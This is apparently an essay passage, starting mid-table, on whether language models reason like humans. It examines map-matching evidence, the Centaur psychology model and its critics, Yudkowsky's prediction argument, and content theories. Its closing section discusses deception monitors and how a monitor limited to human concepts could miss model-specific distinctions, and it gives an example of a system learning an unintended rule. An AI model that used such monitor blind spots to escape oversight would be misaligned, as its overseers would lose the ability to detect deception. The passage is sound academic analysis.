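| The model uses the coordinates | Changing a represented location changes the answers to match | Partial for abstract movement problems. The experiments on real places only switched neurons off. |
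| The geometry matches a brain's | Brain recordings and hidden states for the same places, with controls for which places people mention together | Brain studies have used stories, sentences and pictures, not navigation |
| Both systems use the same algorithm | A test on which rival algorithms predict different results, run on both systems | Relational-reasoning transplants show how some models combine facts, but not whether brains do the same |
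| Both reason alike in new situations | Correct predictions, made in advance, about how both will behave in unfamiliar cases | Mixed results from psychology experiments |

A model could meet the fourth condition without the third, as the example of encrypted calculation shows.

The last claim goes beyond the fourth because a system may do more than run the algorithm that works in familiar cases. Suppose a person and a model both choose between routes by comparing straight-line distances, and this works well until a flood closes the only bridge. The person stops relying on straight-line distance and looks for another crossing. The model might do the same or might keep recommending the bridge, and we couldn't determine which from their earlier choices.

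### How much a match should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a match as evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model reasons about places as people do, and *E* the discovery of a matching map. Then

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) *P*(*H*) / [*P*(*E* | *H*) *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* | not *H*) *P*(not *H*)].

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a researcher starts out 30 per cent confident in *H*. She expects a matching map with probability 0.95 if the model's reasoning is humanlike and 0.90 if it isn't, since a good map helps with predicting text either way. After finding the map, her confidence should be

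(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.285/0.915 ≈ 0.31.

Suppose she has a test that a humanlike reasoner would pass with probability 0.6 and any other system with probability 0.1. A pass would raise her confidence from 0.30 to 0.72, even though a humanlike model would fail the test 40 per cent of the time.

| Evidence | Probability if humanlike | Probability if not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
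|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching map | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| More selective test | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, failing to find a map would change her confidence more than finding one would. Finding many maps would not raise it much either. Ten matching maps, of cities, colours, months and so on, would raise it to 0.42 if each were independent evidence, but they would not be, because the same co-occurrence statistics can produce all of them.

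The figure of 0.90 comes from the convergence argument. Someone who doubts that capable learners converge might expect a model with unfamiliar reasoning to have a matching map only 30 per cent of the time. For that person, finding a matching map would raise the probability of humanlike reasoning from 0.30 to 0.58. The stronger the convergence argument is, the weaker a matching map is as evidence that a model reasons like a person.

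### Competence and likeness

If every capable learner ends up with much the same map of the world, having that map is a sign of competence about the world, but it doesn't show that a language model reasons like a human. Similarly, a satellite navigation device's excellent map doesn't show that it thinks like a driver.

Some maps may be more specific to people. If models converge on shared human practices, as *Reality and Practice* argues, they have learned something that a learner without access to human culture probably wouldn't learn. But a model could learn these practices without reasoning as people do, just as an anthropologist can learn how a community classifies its food without coming to think as its members do.

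Shared mistakes are usually more informative than shared successes, because there are many ways to be wrong. But language models may have learned the mistakes from text, which could explain their humanlike errors about the direction of Reno. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing an invented country in which one town in the eastern province lies west of a town in the western province. If people and models both misjudged the direction between the two towns, the models could not have copied that answer from earlier text about the country, since none exists.

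Shared limits are informative for a similar reason. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 19 is best against someone who asks for 20, 18 is best against 19, and so on, so a request suggests how many steps ahead a player has thought. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports that nearly all the approaches tested failed to reproduce the distribution of people's requests.

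In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) propose comparing people and models on error patterns and response times as well as accuracy. They compare average response times, but a model's average depends heavily on the computer that runs it. A more useful test would be whether the problems that take people longest also require the most computation from the model.

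### What people's text might teach a model

Imitation could still lead to humanlike reasoning, because people write down their working as well as their conclusions. They explain why they abandoned an approach, and they argue with themselves. A model that has to predict the next line of a worked solution may do best by learning to carry out the step that produces it.

Reproducing the human process may also be the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 38 = 26 instead of 14. A model could memorise many such answers separately, but it could predict all of them by learning the child's faulty procedure.

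*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that brains can also be described as predictors of the next piece of sensory data. Being trained to predict therefore doesn't make a model's thinking unlike a person's. Nor does it make the two similar, because many different mechanisms can predict the same data.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a language model trained on human behaviour, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then added a small set of parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained only the added ones to predict those choices.

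Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one experiment. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without Centaur's extra training. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the choice a person actually made, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models and 0.56 for Llama.

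Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. It predicted choices better than a cognitive model when a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two. The cognitive model transferred poorly to the gambling task, so it was easy to beat there. Centaur also did better than Llama on logic problems, which were left out of its training data (1.65 against 1.92), but there was no cognitive model to compare it with.

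In a study where participants had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent, Centaur was right about people 64 per cent of the time and about the agent 35 per cent of the time. The original participants had also found the agent harder to predict. This shared weakness is stronger evidence of humanlike reasoning than a good fit is, although Centaur was trained to reproduce people's failures as well as their successes.

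### Predicting choices and making them

A model can predict people's choices well without being able to behave like a person. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and switches once in 100 choices, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a player following that rule would never switch machines.

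Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* by feeding Centaur its own choices instead of a person's. In a task of this kind, Centaur adapted only weakly after the machines changed, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training made worse predictions but adapted more convincingly. The models were predicting choices simulated by a standard learning model rather than made by people, so the test is better evidence about Centaur's own behaviour than about how well it predicts people.

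They also tested Centaur on the *horizon task*, in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have only one. Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in the same task (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Different patterns of choices can earn similar totals, but the findings about exploration are harder to reconcile. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data.

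Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and removed the information it would need to understand each task. Without the instructions, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four. With only the sequence of choices left, it outperformed them on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

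The result suggests that Centaur can beat a cognitive model without knowing what the task is. But it predicted worse in every altered condition than in the original one, so it uses the task information when it has it. Liu and Ding also gave it a misleading instruction to always answer "J", and took its failure to do so as evidence that it doesn't follow instructions. That test is less convincing because the text still recorded a person's earlier choices, including ones that broke the instruction. A reader who fully understood the instruction would also expect the person to keep breaking it.

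People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Bowers (2025) reported that the language model Centaur sometimes repeated 256 perfectly. Centaur also answered accurately when asked to respond within a millisecond, which no person could do. The model only wrote that response time as text, so it is weak evidence of how long the computation took. The digit results are better evidence about whether Centaur reasons like people, because a limited short-term memory shapes how people solve many other problems.

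### Prediction and explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that a model could behave like a person under every manipulation and still give psychologists no theoretical insight. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the same method could model data from any source, human or not, because it proposes no mechanism of cognition.

Da Pelo and colleagues describe a related mistake, the *ascription fallacy*, in which someone sees an AI system perform like a person and then explains its performance by the theory that explains the person's. They gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks and asked them to predict 300 human decisions. Some predicted them about as well as Centaur without any training on psychology experiments. Language models without that training also matched brain recordings to a similar degree.

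These comparisons show that neither result depends on what Centaur learned from the experiments. The results could still be related to human thought, because the other models had also learned from human text. Ruling that out would require a control that had learned from something else.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Strittmatter had also worked on the critique by Namazova and colleagues. In the new study, AI agents invented theories of how people choose between two products based on several ratings of differing reliability. The agents designed experiments to distinguish between rival theories, ran them on Centaur instead of people, and rewrote whichever theory did worse. They repeated this 25 times.

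The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with human participants. The better one assumes that people check the most reliable ratings first and stop if one difference stands out, but otherwise weigh all the ratings together. Its mean squared error in predicting how often people chose each product was 0.021, a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The agents' starting theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories developed from the ten human experiments themselves did only slightly better than the final theory, with an error of 0.018.

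Centaur must therefore capture some real regularities in how people make these choices, but the starting theories were very simple, and the choices resembled ones in its training data. Jagadish and colleagues also explain that the method can work with an imperfect simulator because Centaur only has to get right the differences that separate the rival theories. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which supports this use of the model, accepts that researchers still debate how well Centaur generalises to entirely new kinds of experiment.

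This is the right kind of evidence for judging whether reasoning is shared, because people could have contradicted the theories' predictions. However, it covers only what Centaur chooses, not how it arrives at the choice.

### Predicting people without thinking like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can require abilities that its writer lacked, which is a reason to expect imitation to produce unfamiliar reasoning. A writer can pick the prime numbers 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A model reading from left to right reaches 10403 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. Similarly, a writer may have spent hours on a paragraph that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of layers for each token.

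The argument also affects how to interpret errors that models share with people. A model has to predict which mistake a person will make, while the person makes it without any such prediction. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a character well enough to reproduce his errors without being prone to them herself. Researchers looking for shared errors should therefore ask the model for the correct answer, not for what a typical person would say.

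He concludes that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking like people, because their task is different from being a person, and harder. The examples show that perfect prediction would require more than human ability. They are weaker evidence of what real training produces, since a model with limited capacity will not crack every code on the internet, and may do better by learning the common procedures that people use. A commenter on the essay also noted that the task's difficulty is irrelevant, because if a different task leads to different thinking, it would do so even if it were easier.

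So the training objective alone doesn't settle whether a model reasons like a person, and the answer may vary by task. A model might copy the steps people write down for long division but find its own way to recognise an author's style, because people don't write down how they do that. The helix that some models use to add numbers may be an unfamiliar method for a familiar problem. The reader who questioned the relevance of difficulty also pointed out that developers now train models partly on synthetic data and human feedback, so conclusions about pure imitation apply only in part to current systems.

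### What text leaves out

Text is also a poor record of some things that people know. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words on matters such as how emotional a word is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and which parts of the body they use with it.

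The researchers compared the relations among words as well as the individual ratings. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of them work, gives the example that pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, although pasta is much more like noodles in appearance and taste. The models' representations were closest to people's for features unrelated to the senses or movement, less close for sensory features, and least close for movement features.

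Models trained on images as well as text, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, were more similar to people than text-only models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM. This fits the idea that the missing experience matters, but GPT-4 is also more capable than GPT-3.5 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

A model could match a city's layout and still lack much of what its residents know about it. Someone who walks to work knows which street is exhausting in summer and chooses a route with that in mind. If people's reasoning about places depends on such knowledge, a model that matches only the layout has only part of what they reason with.

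### What a map is a map of

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a model's map is about places, but structure alone cannot establish this. Four towns evenly spaced around a lake have the same pattern of distances as four seasons evenly spaced around a year. Given only the distances, nobody could tell which a system represents.

Fodor and Lepore object that even a perfect match between two maps doesn't establish what either map is about. One reply is that an irregular map of 10,000 cities has far fewer possible interpretations than a small or regular one. This helps match two maps, as in unpaired translation between text models, but the objection still applies.

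Another reply is that a state represents Paris because the word "Paris" causes it. But then the state could equally represent the city, the word, or a typical context in which the word appears. This is the same problem Fodor raised with the badly lit horse.

Landau and Keren explain that, according to *teleosemantic* theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Classic versions derive that function from evolution. A frog's neuron might represent flies, for instance, because frogs that used it to catch flies survived. A language model didn't evolve, so under a strictly evolutionary theory its states don't represent anything.

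Donald Davidson raised a difficulty for such theories by imagining Swampman, whom lightning accidentally creates as an exact copy of a person. Swampman has the same internal organisation as the person but no history, so on the classic theory his thoughts are initially about nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true at first, but argues that Swampman's states would acquire content as he learned from his successes and failures. Functions can come from learning as well as from evolution, and training gives a language model a history of learning.

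Shea's reply allows that a model's states could represent places, but leaves open whether they do. Training keeps a state because the state improves text prediction, so its function might be to track cities or only the words that go with them. Landau and Keren recommend identifying which internal states carry the content, how they contribute to success or failure at a task, and how later parts of the system use them. If a model uses the same state to plan routes, estimate travel times and detect impossible itineraries in stories, it is much more plausible that the state tracks the city.

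These are mostly the experiments one would run to test whether the model uses its map. A researcher who wants to know how a model plans a route can therefore make progress without choosing a theory of content. The choice matters more for a claim such as "the model believes that Reno is east of San Diego", which is true only if some internal state of the model is about Reno.

### What shared concepts could offer safety

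Designers will find AI systems easier to inspect if the systems represent the world with concepts that people share. A monitor for deception, for example, works best if the system has a representation matching what people call deception. This is why natural abstractions appeal to some alignment researchers. Shared concepts would also make instructions easier to convey, because "keep away from the hospital" would refer to the same region for the person and the system.

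Convergence among AI models doesn't guarantee this benefit. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could agree on a distinction that people have no concept for. Researchers might still locate it, measure when it is active and test what it does, even if they could not say what it means. They could use it as a warning sign, but a monitor built only from familiar categories would miss it.

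The AI company Conjecture went further and made humanlike thinking the aim of a safety proposal. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". They would copy the logical steps of human thought, but not the brain's neurons. Conjecture hopes such systems would stay within a human range of abilities and fail in familiar ways. As a test, replacing people in any organisation with these systems should not greatly change how the organisation behaves.

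Conjecture did not expect ordinary training on human text to produce systems that reason like people. It treats large models trained end to end as black boxes, and proposes combining simpler parts that people understand. So its proposal gives a reason to want humanlike reasoning, but no evidence that training on human text leads to it. Readers objected that Conjecture didn't explain how to build these systems or how they would compete with conventional ones. Some also doubted that humanlike systems would be safe, given how often people and companies do harm. Conjecture's answer is that people have long experience of human failures and know roughly how to limit them.

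A matching map would be weak evidence that a system reasons like a person. The system could still have different goals, just as a burglar and a postal worker can use the same map of a neighbourhood. Its behaviour could also be hard to predict in new conditions. Suppose developers train a delivery system in a city where the nearest depot is always the cheapest to use. The system could learn to choose the nearest depot or the cheapest one, and both rules would fit the training data and use the same map. The rules would lead to different choices only in a city where the nearest depot was not the cheapest, and examining the map beforehand would not reveal which rule the system had learned.
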